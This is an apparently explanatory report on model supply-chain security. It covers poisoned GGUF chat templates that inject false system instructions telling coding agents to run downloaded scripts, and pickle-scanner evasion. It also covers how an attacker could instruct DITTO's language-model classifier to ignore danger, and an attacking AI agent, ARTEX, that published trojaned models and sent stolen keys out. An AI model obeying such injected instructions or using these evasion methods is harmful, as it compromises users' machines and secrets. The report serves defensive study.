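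Even a registry may be able to review all of its chat templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face had about 180,000 GGUF repositories, but Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among them. A small team could read that many, although an attacker can disguise a condition so that a quick reader or a pattern-matching scanner misses it. The poisoned models passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the research was published.

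Attackers can also use a template to run code on the host if the engine doesn't restrict what templates can do. In 2024 a researcher showed that llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, rendered templates without a sandbox, so a template could run any Python code. Its developers fixed this, but the fix doesn't block templates that only add text.

### One fake model, three ways in

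The fake Llama model that an AI agent published on 24 November 2026 combined malicious pickle files, repository code and a chat template. According to ThreatRoundup, which summarises JFrog's research, the configuration file pointed to Python files that collected passwords and keys from the server's environment. Two pickle files contained the same program. The chat template included an attempt to break out of its sandbox and run code.

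The agent was ARTEX, a system built to attack computers that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The stolen data, including the agent's own keys, went to a Hugging Face repository, so on a company's network the theft would have looked much like ordinary traffic between a model server and the Hub.

Default settings would have stopped all three attempts. Transformers doesn't run repository code unless the user allows it, and it renders templates in a sandbox. PyTorch 2.6 and later rejects the pickle files. A user would have been at risk if they had turned on `trust_remote_code`, loaded the pickle files in an older version of PyTorch, or run a server that renders templates without a sandbox.

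The agent's second fake had no weights and relied on its Python files. Hugging Face gave no warning about it, and a company that checks only the format of the weights would not have flagged it either. The program also looked for particular folders and databases, as if its author had a specific model-serving platform in mind.

### Unread space in GGUF files

A GGUF file contains a whole model. It starts with a header and a metadata table, which includes the chat template. These are followed by a table of every tensor's position and size, some padding, and finally the weights. An engine such as llama.cpp uses the tensor table to find the weights and reads only the parts of the file it needs.

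The engine therefore doesn't read anything after the last tensor, and it gives no warning that extra data is there. That data can't do anything unless another program extracts and starts it.

The Mir2k account, one of two that Düzgün's scan caught, solved that problem by changing its chat templates on 26 November so that the models' replies would include a request to run the hidden program. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the two models' uploads to 22 and 24 November, so the owner waited two to four days before activating them. Each file had an 11.47-megabyte program behind the weights. The program is less than a thousandth of the size of the insurance firm's model, too small to notice from the size of the download.

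The same scan found three models from another account, timdedid, whose templates targeted coding agents. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), these three models had 482 downloads and the two Mir2k models had 1,946. The total of 2,428 may count some people more than once, and it includes copies downloaded before the Mir2k templates changed. The number of computers the attackers reached is unknown.

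Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public repositories and found five malicious models, a very low rate. According to Faisal, only 226,310 of those repositories contained GGUF files, the format that carried the attack, which makes the rate for that format about one in 45,000. Both rates are probably minimums, since the scan could only find the methods it was designed to detect. But the scan is good evidence that these methods were still rare in late November, and that the poisoned templates from laboratory studies were by then being used in real attacks.

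Hidden bytes are easy to detect in principle. A tool can use the tensor table to find where the last tensor ends and compare that position with the file size. It must scan everything after that point, because one of the Mir2k files ended in about half a megabyte of filler, which would fool a tool that reads only the last few kilobytes. The other file contained a compressed copy of the hidden program, which lacked the patterns that antivirus software uses to recognise a Windows program.

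Düzgün also published gguf-radar, a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without the hidden bytes or poisoned template and leaves the weights unchanged. The rebuilt file has a new hash, which the firm would have to record in place of the old one.

### What safetensors rules out

Hugging Face designed safetensors as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the tensors' values. The format has no instructions to look up or call functions, so a loader that follows the format has no code to run.

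The format also rules out Mir2k's method of hiding a program at the end of the file. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader refuses a file if the tensors listed in the header don't fill it exactly, so a model with a program added to the end would fail to load.

| | Pickle | GGUF | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the weights file call functions? | Yes, unless the loader restricts it | No | No |
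| Can extra bytes follow the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Where is the chat template? | In a separate file | Usually in the same file | In a separate file |
| Can the repository's Python files run? | If the user permits it | Not in engines such as llama.cpp | If the user permits it |
| Can training have made the model harmful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table's last three rows list risks that safetensors doesn't remove. A repository with safe weights can contain a poisoned template in a small text file next to them, or Python files that steal keys. Safetensors also doesn't affect behaviour that someone trained into the weights. An attacker can still hide a program in the weights themselves, as the EvilModel study did in 2021 by altering the low bits of each weight, where changes barely affect the model. Another program would have to extract the hidden one, as with the bytes at the end of a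 GGUF file.

A repository may offer the same weights as both pickle and safetensors. Transformers normally prefers safetensors but can fall back to pickle if there is no safetensors file. Setting `use_safetensors=True` makes it fail instead. If a model exists only as pickle, the firm can convert it, but this requires opening the pickle file once. It makes sense to do that on an offline machine that holds no secrets, with `weights_only` on.

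Siddiq and colleagues describe safetensors adoption as low but give no percentage. This may be out of date for new models, since Transformers has saved weights in safetensors by default since late 2023. It better fits the older models that still lead the Hub's download list.

GGUF's share depends heavily on which models one counts. The 226,310 GGUF repositories in November make up about 7% of all public model repositories. Among quantised models, GGUF's share was about 89.5% in April, according to Fogel and colleagues. The second figure is more relevant to the insurance firm because the firm needs a compressed model. In most cases the available file will be GGUF, with a chat template inside and room for extra bytes at the end.

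### If custom code is off, is loading safe?

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off does not guarantee that a model is safe to load, though many organisations rely on this rule. A model can run code through pickle files as well as Python files, and several flaws that researchers reported in 2026 let the library run a model's Python files without permission.

The Transformers flaw that Pluto Security found let a configuration file bypass the permission check and bring in code from a second repository. The code came in through a feature that downloaded kernels, small programs that speed up a model's calculations on a graphics card, without checking `trust_remote_code`. The developers had seen part of the danger, since the library removed the relevant field when it saved a configuration file, but it did not do so when it loaded a file from a stranger.

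The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in the 27 weeks before the fix. This overstates the exposure because the attack also required the optional kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that machines with the kernels package were the most valuable targets, since production servers with graphics cards often have it installed. That is plausible, but neither count shows how many servers had both packages. The company cites the fake Privacy Filter as evidence that such attacks happen, but that attack used a different method and required the user to run a script.

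The slow uptake of the fix is more worrying. Nearly three months after version 5.3.0 came out, the vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, around 23% of the total.

A second flaw in Transformers affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), a public vulnerability record, reports that part of the loader took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's configuration file. Publishers could therefore allow their code to run even if the user had set the option to off.

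Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, checked for custom code while downloading a model, but a later loading step decided separately which files to use. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) found two ways to get custom code past the check. In one, the publisher gave a file a name that the loader treated as custom code but the check did not. In the other, the publisher changed the repository after the check but before Diffusers requested the rest of the download from the Hub.

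The gap between the two requests lasted only about 0.3 seconds. An attacker could hardly time a change to catch one chosen victim, but the owner of a popular repository could keep making brief changes and expect to catch some downloads. Pinning protects against this version of the attack because both requests then fetch the same commit. It doesn't help with the first version if the pinned revision already contains the malicious file.

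Another researcher, known as Vancir, reported three related cases. In two of them, the model came from a folder on the user's own computer, so the download step, which included the check, never ran. A firm that had copied its models to internal storage could therefore have lost this protection.

Hugging Face fixed these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, which moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, while Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, gives 1 May. Zaban and Shani also found a related weakness in Transformers that affects users who do allow custom code. Some loading routes could fetch newer code than the revision the library had just looked up. When this happens, the library prints a warning that recommends pinning a revision, but runs the code anyway.

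Leaving `trust_remote_code` off is still right because it blocks the simplest attack and would have blocked the Python files in both of the AI agent's fakes. But the setting works only if the library's check has no flaw, and in 2026 two of Hugging Face's main libraries had such flaws. The firm should therefore limit what a successful attack could reach. It can load models under an account that has no access to customer records, and keep the gateway, which holds the keys to the paid service, on a different machine. It can also block most outgoing connections from the model server. If the server must download from the Hub, ThreatRoundup recommends blocking uploads to the Hub, which would have stopped the AI agent's program from sending the keys it stole back to Hugging Face.

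## What scanning a model file can establish

Hugging Face scans uploaded files automatically and shows the results on each model's page. If the insurance firm's engineer finds no warning on the volunteer's model page, that is far from enough to establish that the model is safe.

A scan result shows whether a scanner found known patterns in a particular file. For example, a clean result might mean that on 5 December 2026, version 1.0.4 of the scanner PickleScan read the file with a given SHA-256 hash and found none of the functions on its list of dangerous ones. That result doesn't apply to a new file the publisher uploads, and the same file may fail a later scan if PickleScan's developers add a function to the list. The result also doesn't cover the chat template or what someone trained the model to do.

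Some model files have no valid scan result, so an engineer cannot infer anything from the absence of a warning on them. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 9,544 pickle files they found, 685 had no valid scan result.

Most model scanners concentrate on pickle because a pickle file can call almost any function while it loads. In March 2025, Kellas, Li and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month (*PickleBall*, 2025). Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of the newer repositories they examined. New models are evidently moving to other formats, but people still download the old ones. The insurance firm's chat model is a GGUF file, but if the firm also runs a small, older model to sort customers' messages, that one could well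 be a pickle.

### Six scanners compared

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle models to test their tool, PickleBall. Others have reused the collection, so tools can be roughly compared. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) used it to compare their tool, ModelShield, with several existing ones. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested the tool RE-MOAT on a slightly corrected version. Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 1,051 files, about a third of them from the same collection.

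| Tool | What it examines | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Functions named in the file, against a list of forbidden ones | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | Functions named in the file, against lists of forbidden and allowed ones | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleBall | Functions the file calls, against a list derived from the library's source code | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 |
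| DITTO | How the file would use each function | 0 of 92 | about 7 of 959 |
| RE-MOAT | What the model does to the computer, against a list of expected actions | 21 of 80 | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | What the model does to the computer, against patterns of harmful actions | 37 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

The bottom two rows look poor at detection, but this has a lot to do with what counts as a malicious file.

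### Lists of forbidden and allowed functions

ModelScan and PickleScan read a pickle file's instructions without running them and note the functions it names. ModelScan flags those on its list of forbidden functions. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also has a list of harmless functions and leaves the user to judge any function on neither list. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) doubt that relying on users' judgment works, since most users lack the expertise.

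A list can't separate safe from dangerous uses of the same function. Python's `getattr` fetches part of an object by name. The popular YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild a piece of the network, but an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. According to Ali and Case, this function caused ModelScan's 16 false alarms, and PickleScan raised the same 16.

Attackers can also avoid the forbidden names. Python and its machine-learning libraries contain many obscure functions that call a dangerous one internally. Liu and colleagues searched for such functions automatically and found 133 that an attacker could exploit. The best of the four scanners they tested missed 89% of them.

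Some scanners never find the pickle data. A model file may be an archive that contains other compressed files, and each framework unpacks it in its own way. Liu and colleagues identified 22 routes by which five common frameworks load pickle data, and all the scanners missed 19 of them. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that the framework would still load. Seven of these worked against every scanner.

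In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them. The site's scanner, PickleScan, had not flagged either one. The publisher had compressed the files in an unusual format, and they were broken partway through. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before searching it for dangerous functions, so a broken file produced an error and no warning. But Python carries out a pickle's instructions one by one, so the malicious ones, which came before the break, still ran.

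ReversingLabs called the technique nullifAI and thought the two models looked like a test of it. This is plausible because PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files. CNCF, a cloud-software foundation, also records this response in its catalogue entry *nullifAI*.

That repair fixed one gap. Later in 2025, the developers of several affected tools, including PickleScan, acknowledged the findings of Liu and colleagues, but many of the gaps remained in 2026. When Ali and Case tested four scanners that don't run the model against ten loading routes, the best scanner detected five and PickleScan detected three.

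By then someone had used one of these routes in an attack. On 27 March 2026, a repository labelled as a Qwen2 model appeared on Hugging Face with a file that gave the attacker remote control. It stayed there for three days and had 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. Ali and Case, who found it, know of no earlier real attack that used a route from the hide-and-seek study. The weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, so checking its size would have exposed it.

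Allowing only known functions has the opposite problem of flagging harmless files. Fickling, a free scanner from the security company Trail of Bits, takes this approach and flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it could scan in the DITTO study. Its results also vary widely between studies. On the PickleBall collection, Ali and Case found that it missed 82 of the 84 malicious files, largely because it couldn't read PyTorch's archives. Digregorio and colleagues, who used an earlier version, found that it missed none and flagged 38% of the harmless files. A firm should therefore test a scanner on its own models, with its own settings, before relying on a published error rate.

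*Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, where the scanners didn't detect it. The company has an interest in showing that rival tools fail, but the test is still evidence.

### A list derived from the library's own code

A single list for every machine-learning library will always be too short for some and too long for others. PickleBall makes a separate one for each library:

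1. It analyses the library's source code to find every type of object that the library's models can contain.
2. It lists the functions needed to rebuild those objects.
3. When the user loads a model, it takes the place of Python's pickle module and stops if the file calls anything else.

PickleBall blocks a malicious file instead of issuing a warning, so nobody has to interpret the result. It stopped all 84 malicious models and added about 2.6% to the loading time. It also blocked 51 harmless models, a fifth of the harmless ones, and Qin and colleagues note that 36 of the 51 were YOLO models.

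PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, the usual alternative, is even stricter. It refused 38% of the harmless files when Digregorio and colleagues tested it on nearly the same collection. Refusals like these weaken security because developers respond by turning the protection off. Kellas and colleagues found that the language-processing library flair turns it off for its users because its own models won't load otherwise.

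PickleBall works only on pickle files and only while they load. An attacker could also try to build an attack entirely from functions the library needs, though this is much harder than calling a system command directly.

### Analysing how a file uses a function

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to separate the two uses of `getattr`. It lets the framework's own loader unpack the file, which avoids missing routes. It then simulates the pickle instructions, recording the risky ones without executing them. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which classifies the file as probably harmless or probably malicious.

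For the model YOLO11, the record showed that `getattr` fetched an ordinary part of the neural network and that nothing accessed files or the internet. The language model correctly classified it as harmless. For one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 steps to the two that mattered, in which the file fetched `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and called it on a piece of the attacker's text.

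DITTO has the best figures of the six in the table, and its average of four seconds per file is acceptable, but there are several reasons for caution.

About two-thirds of the test files came from the team's own study of where other scanners fail, which puts those scanners at a disadvantage in the comparison. PickleScan's false alarm rate was 28.7% on this set, compared with 6% on the PickleBall collection.

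DITTO's results also depend on which language model it uses. The default was an open DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack. With a small Gemini model, it made no mistakes. The default model produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven of them, its explanation described normal behaviour but its verdict was still "likely malicious".

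Finally, the attacker writes part of the text that the language model reads, and can include instructions to ignore the danger. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still detected the attack, but that is little evidence that it would detect an attacker who can keep trying different wordings.

### Observing the model at run time

The other approach is to load the model on an isolated machine and record its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Disguising a function's name doesn't help an attacker here, because stealing a password file still requires opening it.

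RE-MOAT, from June 2026, uses a list of the actions expected when a model loads and raises an alarm at any other action. Loading one PyTorch model involves much the same actions as loading another, so the list can be short, with between 4 and 21 entries for each combination of framework and task. RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks that Digregorio and colleagues tried, including four that used a weakness that was not yet public. They also ran it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and they confirmed by hand that all of these were malicious. They didn't inspect the other files, so this doesn't show how many malicious files it missed.

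ModelShield, from November 2026, looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is reading a credentials file and then sending data to an outside address. Reading the file alone doesn't match the pattern, which helps avoid false alarms. ModelShield also runs each model on made-up input after loading it, which matters because 19 of the 41 malicious models it found on Hugging Face did harm only when someone used them. ModelScan detected 12 of the 41 and PickleScan detected 23. That comparison favours ModelShield, because the 41 are all models it had caught.

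Most of the missed files in the table do no harm when they run. ModelShield missed 37 files, of which 23 ran normally and did nothing harmful, including 16 that only printed a message. Another nine needed Windows or a package the test machine lacked, four were defective, and one had been mislabelled as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues argue that a file which only prints text isn't an attack. When they relabelled 21 such files as harmless, RE-MOAT's miss rate fell from 26.2% to zero, while PickleBall's false alarm rate rose from 20.5% to 26.5%.

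Both definitions are reasonable, but the broader one suits the insurance firm better. No firm should want to load a model that lets its publisher run code on the firm's server, even if that code only prints "hacked" and does no damage.

More seriously, run-time observation covers only what happens during the test. An attacker can write code that waits for a certain date or input, or that stays inactive if it detects an analysis tool. RE-MOAT has no defence against such code, though Digregorio and colleagues know of no model that contains it. They also had to exclude about 12% of the files they collected because these needed extra packages. Ali and Case recommend combining run-time observation with a scanner that reads the file, since each can find attacks the other misses.

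### Why most alarms are false

An error rate that looks small in a test can be overwhelming on a public hub, because so few models are malicious. The following example uses round numbers:

- A hub holds 3 million models, about as many as Hugging Face, and scans all of them.
- One model in 3,000 is malicious, or 1,000 in total. This is close to what the run-time studies found: 23 in 77,974 files and 41 in 145,000 models.
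- The scanner detects 95% of malicious models.
- It raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones.

The scanner flags 950 malicious models. It also flags 1% of the 2,999,000 harmless ones, which is 29,990. So about 3% of its alarms are real (950 / (950 + 29,990)). If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take one person about three years, and new models would arrive in the meantime.

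Ali and Case ran several file-reading scanners on 10,000 models from their collection. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of these (1.4%) were malicious. ModelShield had detected five of the eight.

For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.03%, or one in 3,000. Most of the test sets are too small to show that a scanner is that good. A common rule of thumb is that if no errors occur in *n* trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. For ModelShield's 252 harmless files, that upper limit is 1.2%, which is higher than the rate in the example. RE-MOAT's result on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence. It had no false alarms in almost 78,000 files, which suggests a rate below one in 25,000, at least for files that load without extra packages.

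In the example, 50 malicious models remain among the 2.97 million that the scanner didn't flag, or about one in 59,000, compared with one in 3,000 before the scan. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it depends on attackers not preparing for the scanner. Several of these tools are free, so an attacker can keep changing a file until it passes, then upload it.

False alarms are less of a problem for the insurance firm than for the hub. With five models and a 1% false alarm rate, the firm would probably see none, and it could spend an afternoon investigating if one did occur.

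### Flagged models in public code

Public counts of unsafe models are easy to misread for the same reason. Protect AI, which develops ModelScan, has scanned Hugging Face with a commercial product since October 2024. It had covered 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by 1 April 2025 and identified 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to its report *4M Models Scanned* (2025).

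Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a sensible policy for a warning, but it means the 51,700 flagged models are risky, not necessarily malicious. Most probably come from people who saved their work in an old format. If one model in 3,000 were malicious, the scanned repositories would contain about 470 malicious models, less than 1% of the number flagged.

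Hugging Face's own labels also include false positives. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a valid result in the study by Qin and colleagues, 5,840 had the label "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr`.

These false alarms affect how to read the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who took their 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database. They found 21,313 mentions of these models in 5,040 code repositories, 419 models that others had derived from them, and 1,239 hosted applications that referred to them.

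To find out how developers used the models, Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They converted each file into a graph that traces the model's name from where it first appears to the function that downloads or loads the model, and found 195 recurring patterns of four kinds. Some programs pass the name straight to the loading function, some store it in a variable first, some send it through a function of their own, and some load the model only under a certain condition. These conditions were practical, such as whether a downloaded copy already existed, so they didn't count as checks of the model's origin.

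The count of mentions overstates the danger. The most-mentioned model, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The flagged model with the most direct derivatives (100) is Ultralytics' YOLO11, which DITTO correctly classified as harmless. A program can also name a model in code that nobody runs, or load the same weights from a safe file, which many repositories offer alongside the unsafe one.

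Nguyen and colleagues tried to address this last point by examining 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could trigger the reported weakness. They concluded that 553 lacked the relevant protection or had turned it off. But the 553 include calls that leave `weights_only` or the choice of safetensors to the library's default, so many would probably be safe on an up-to-date machine. The clearest cases are 48 places where the developer had explicitly allowed the model's own code to run.

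The finding about missing checks is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on whether any particular model is malicious. Hugging Face shows its warnings on a web page, but a program that loads a model by name never displays that page. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the download function should warn the user, or require approval, when someone requests a flagged model. Developers would then see the warning, but at today's false alarm rates they would soon learn to dismiss it.

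## Signatures and provenance records

A scanner looks for dangerous content in a file but can't show who published the file. If someone replaced a laboratory's weights with different ones in a safe format, the scanner would find nothing wrong. A signature helps because it ties a set of files to a publisher. A provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of how, where and from what an artifact was built, can also tie the files to the process that produced them.

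### Signing a model with three files

Software publishers have signed programs for decades, but a model consists of many files that belong together. If a publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the newest weights with an old, faulty chat template, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids this by covering the whole set with one signature. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format and its tools. The publisher's side works like this:

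1. The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, such as `model.sig`, next to the model. The model's own files don't change.

The user's tool then checks the manifest's signature and that the signer is the one the user expects. It also recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the hash listed in the manifest.

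Suppose the insurance firm downloads the laboratory's original model to make its own compressed version. This example simplifies the model to three files and uses invented, shortened hashes.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the firm's disk |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| `config.json` | b240… | b240… |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 59af… | e803… |

The third file contains the chat template. Someone who broke into the download server has changed `==` to `!=` in the line that picks out the firm's standing instructions, so the template now presents customers' messages to the model as instructions from the firm. Only one character in 54 gigabytes has changed, but the hash no longer matches, so verification fails.

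The intruder could put the new hash into the manifest, but then the laboratory's signature would no longer match the manifest. If the intruder also signed the altered manifest with a different key, all the hashes would match and the signature would be valid, and only the check on the signer's identity would fail.

The example depends on the manifest including the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only part of a release, such as the weights or a container image, and treat templates and settings as files anyone may adjust later. The attack in that study worked because of this gap. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

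### A file that the manifest doesn't list

An intruder can also leave the three files alone and add a fourth, `chat_template.jinja`. All three hashes still match, so the signature is still valid. But if a file with that name exists, the Transformers library uses its template instead of the one in `tokenizer_config.json`, so the firm would get the intruder's template.

A verification tool therefore also has to look for files that the manifest doesn't list, and fail if it finds any. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure, before they run the check, that nobody has added, removed or modified files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests that model hubs could reject uploads with unlisted files.

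The manifest has to leave out the signature file, because the tool creates it afterwards, and IBM's command also skips two Git items. In December 2025 the developer ralphbean (2025) proposed that the OMS tool skip several more kinds of file by default, so that people could later add signed statements about a model without breaking the original signature. This is safe as long as no program reads those files when it loads the model, so skipping Python files would defeat the purpose of signing.

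CoSAI also wants users to be able to verify only the files they need, such as the safetensors weights but not a pickle copy in the same repository. This saves time, but the loading library may still load the unchecked files. The firm can prevent this by copying the verified files into an empty folder and loading the model from there.

### Long-lived keys and Sigstore

With key-based signing, the publisher uses the same private key for years and gives out the public key, usually inside a certificate. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes this arrangement for NGC, the company's model catalogue. A user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the OMS tool.

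Anyone who copies the private key can sign as the publisher until users learn of the theft and stop accepting that key. Users also need a reliable way to get the public key. Under NVIDIA's instructions, users download the certificate from the catalogue's own servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A firm that had saved the original certificate would notice the change.

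Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, replaces the long-lived key with a sign-in. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for models. Signing takes these steps:

1. The publisher's computer creates a new key pair for this one release.
2. The publisher signs in with an identity provider, such as Google or the company's own sign-in service. An automated training pipeline can sign in under an identity of its own.
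3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and enters the signature and certificate in a public log. The log's design makes it possible to detect if someone removes or changes an old entry.
5. The publisher discards the private key and uploads the certificate and proof of the log entry with the model.

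Users can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the publisher signed it while the certificate was valid.

The log also lets a laboratory look for signatures it didn't make. If a thief gets into the laboratory's release account and signs a fake model, an entry with the laboratory's identity appears in the public log. Sigstore presents this as protection against a rogue insider, but it protects users only if someone at the laboratory is watching the log and warns them.

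Signing in is easier than guarding a key, but other parts of the signing process can still be difficult. In *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied about 3,900 problem reports from the developers' pages of Sigstore and four other identity-based systems, covering November 2021 to November 2025. Complaints were especially common about command-line tools, verification and the rules that specify which signers to accept. Almost half of the reports concern HashiCorp Vault, which people also use for much besides signing, and the data exclude people who gave up without filing a report. Still, difficulty with verification is worrying because a signature offers protection only if someone checks it.

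### Whose signature to expect

Anyone can produce a valid signature. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have signed their malware through Sigstore with their own email address, and a tool that verified the signature without checking who signed it would have accepted the malware.

The user therefore has to name the expected signer in advance. For IBM's Granite models, the verification command specifies the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's sign-in service as the identity provider. The provider matters as much as the address because the certificate is only as reliable as the provider's check of who was signing in.

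As with hashes, the firm shouldn't copy the expected identity from the model's download page. Better sources are the laboratory's website, a contract or the signature on an earlier release that the firm already trusts. CoSAI likewise recommends that consumers decide which identities to trust before they check signatures. If the publisher is an anonymous volunteer, a signature can at least show that the same account holder made this version and the last one.

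A "Signed" badge on a web page is no substitute for checking the signature. NVIDIA illustrates its badge with the NGC page for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained but NVIDIA signed. The signature shows that NVIDIA released these files, but proving that they match Meta's would require a signature from Meta. NVIDIA also signs just before publication, while CoSAI advises signing as early as possible because an insider could alter a model between training and release.

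A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is up to date. A dishonest registry could deliver last year's version, with a known fault but a valid signature. The firm can prevent this by specifying the exact version as well as the signer.

### What an attestation can show about training

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. An ordinary OMS signature covers only the first, while a provenance attestation covers the second.

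Signatures and provenance records can both use in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim about them. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean points out that a model signature, a provenance attestation and a bill of materials can all take this form, with different predicates.

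The best-known standard for provenance is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), its attestations record who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of the dependencies. SLSA grades builds by how hard this record is to falsify. At Build Level 1 a record exists, but the developer may have written it by hand. At Level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs it. At Level 3 the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code, which makes a record hard to forge even for the project's developers. Some descriptions, including the one in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), still use an older scheme with four levels.

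The table applies these records to a model's training, assuming that the signature is valid and comes from the expected party.

| Record | What it shows about training | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OMS signature | Nothing; it shows who approved the files | How anyone trained the model |
| SLSA Level 1 | The developer's own account of the process | Whether that account is true |
| SLSA Level 3 | A build service's account of which code it ran, with which recorded inputs | Whether the service is secure, and whether the data was harmful |
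| Signed test result | The signer's report of a score | Whether the test was fair, and how the model behaves outside it |

For ordinary software, a sceptic can repeat the build and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that independent rebuilds of over 96% of the packages in one Debian release give identical files. Training is much harder to repeat. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists randomness, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimisations among the reasons. Large models are also very expensive to train, and laboratories rarely release the data. Even the compression of a finished model is usually too poorly documented to repeat. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed.

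A user has to take a training attestation largely on trust. It is still useful because it commits a named party to a specific account of how the model was trained. If a dataset later turns out to contain poisoned examples, the attestations show which models were trained on it, provided the laboratories told the truth.

Provenance records can be more useful to the firm for the insurance adapter, which its own data team trained. The firm controls the data, the code and the machines, and the adapter is small enough to retrain if someone doubts the record.

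### A gate that asks for evidence

An attestation has no effect until someone acts on it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a checkpoint that every model, dataset or package must pass before it enters a company's training or production systems. The publisher supplies two sets of claims:

- Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings, hardware and logs of the training run.
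- Release claims cover the file's hash and format, any custom code, scan and test results, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

Attestations bind the training claims to the model's hash, so nobody can reuse those claims for a different file. The release claims come as a bill of materials, together with signatures and scan reports. The gate checks any signatures, scans the files and applies the company's rules. It then allows, blocks or quarantines the artifact and records why.

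In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team can ask the publisher for a signature or convert the model to a safe format. If the company has an isolated test machine, it can load the model there and block it if it tries to contact an outside server.

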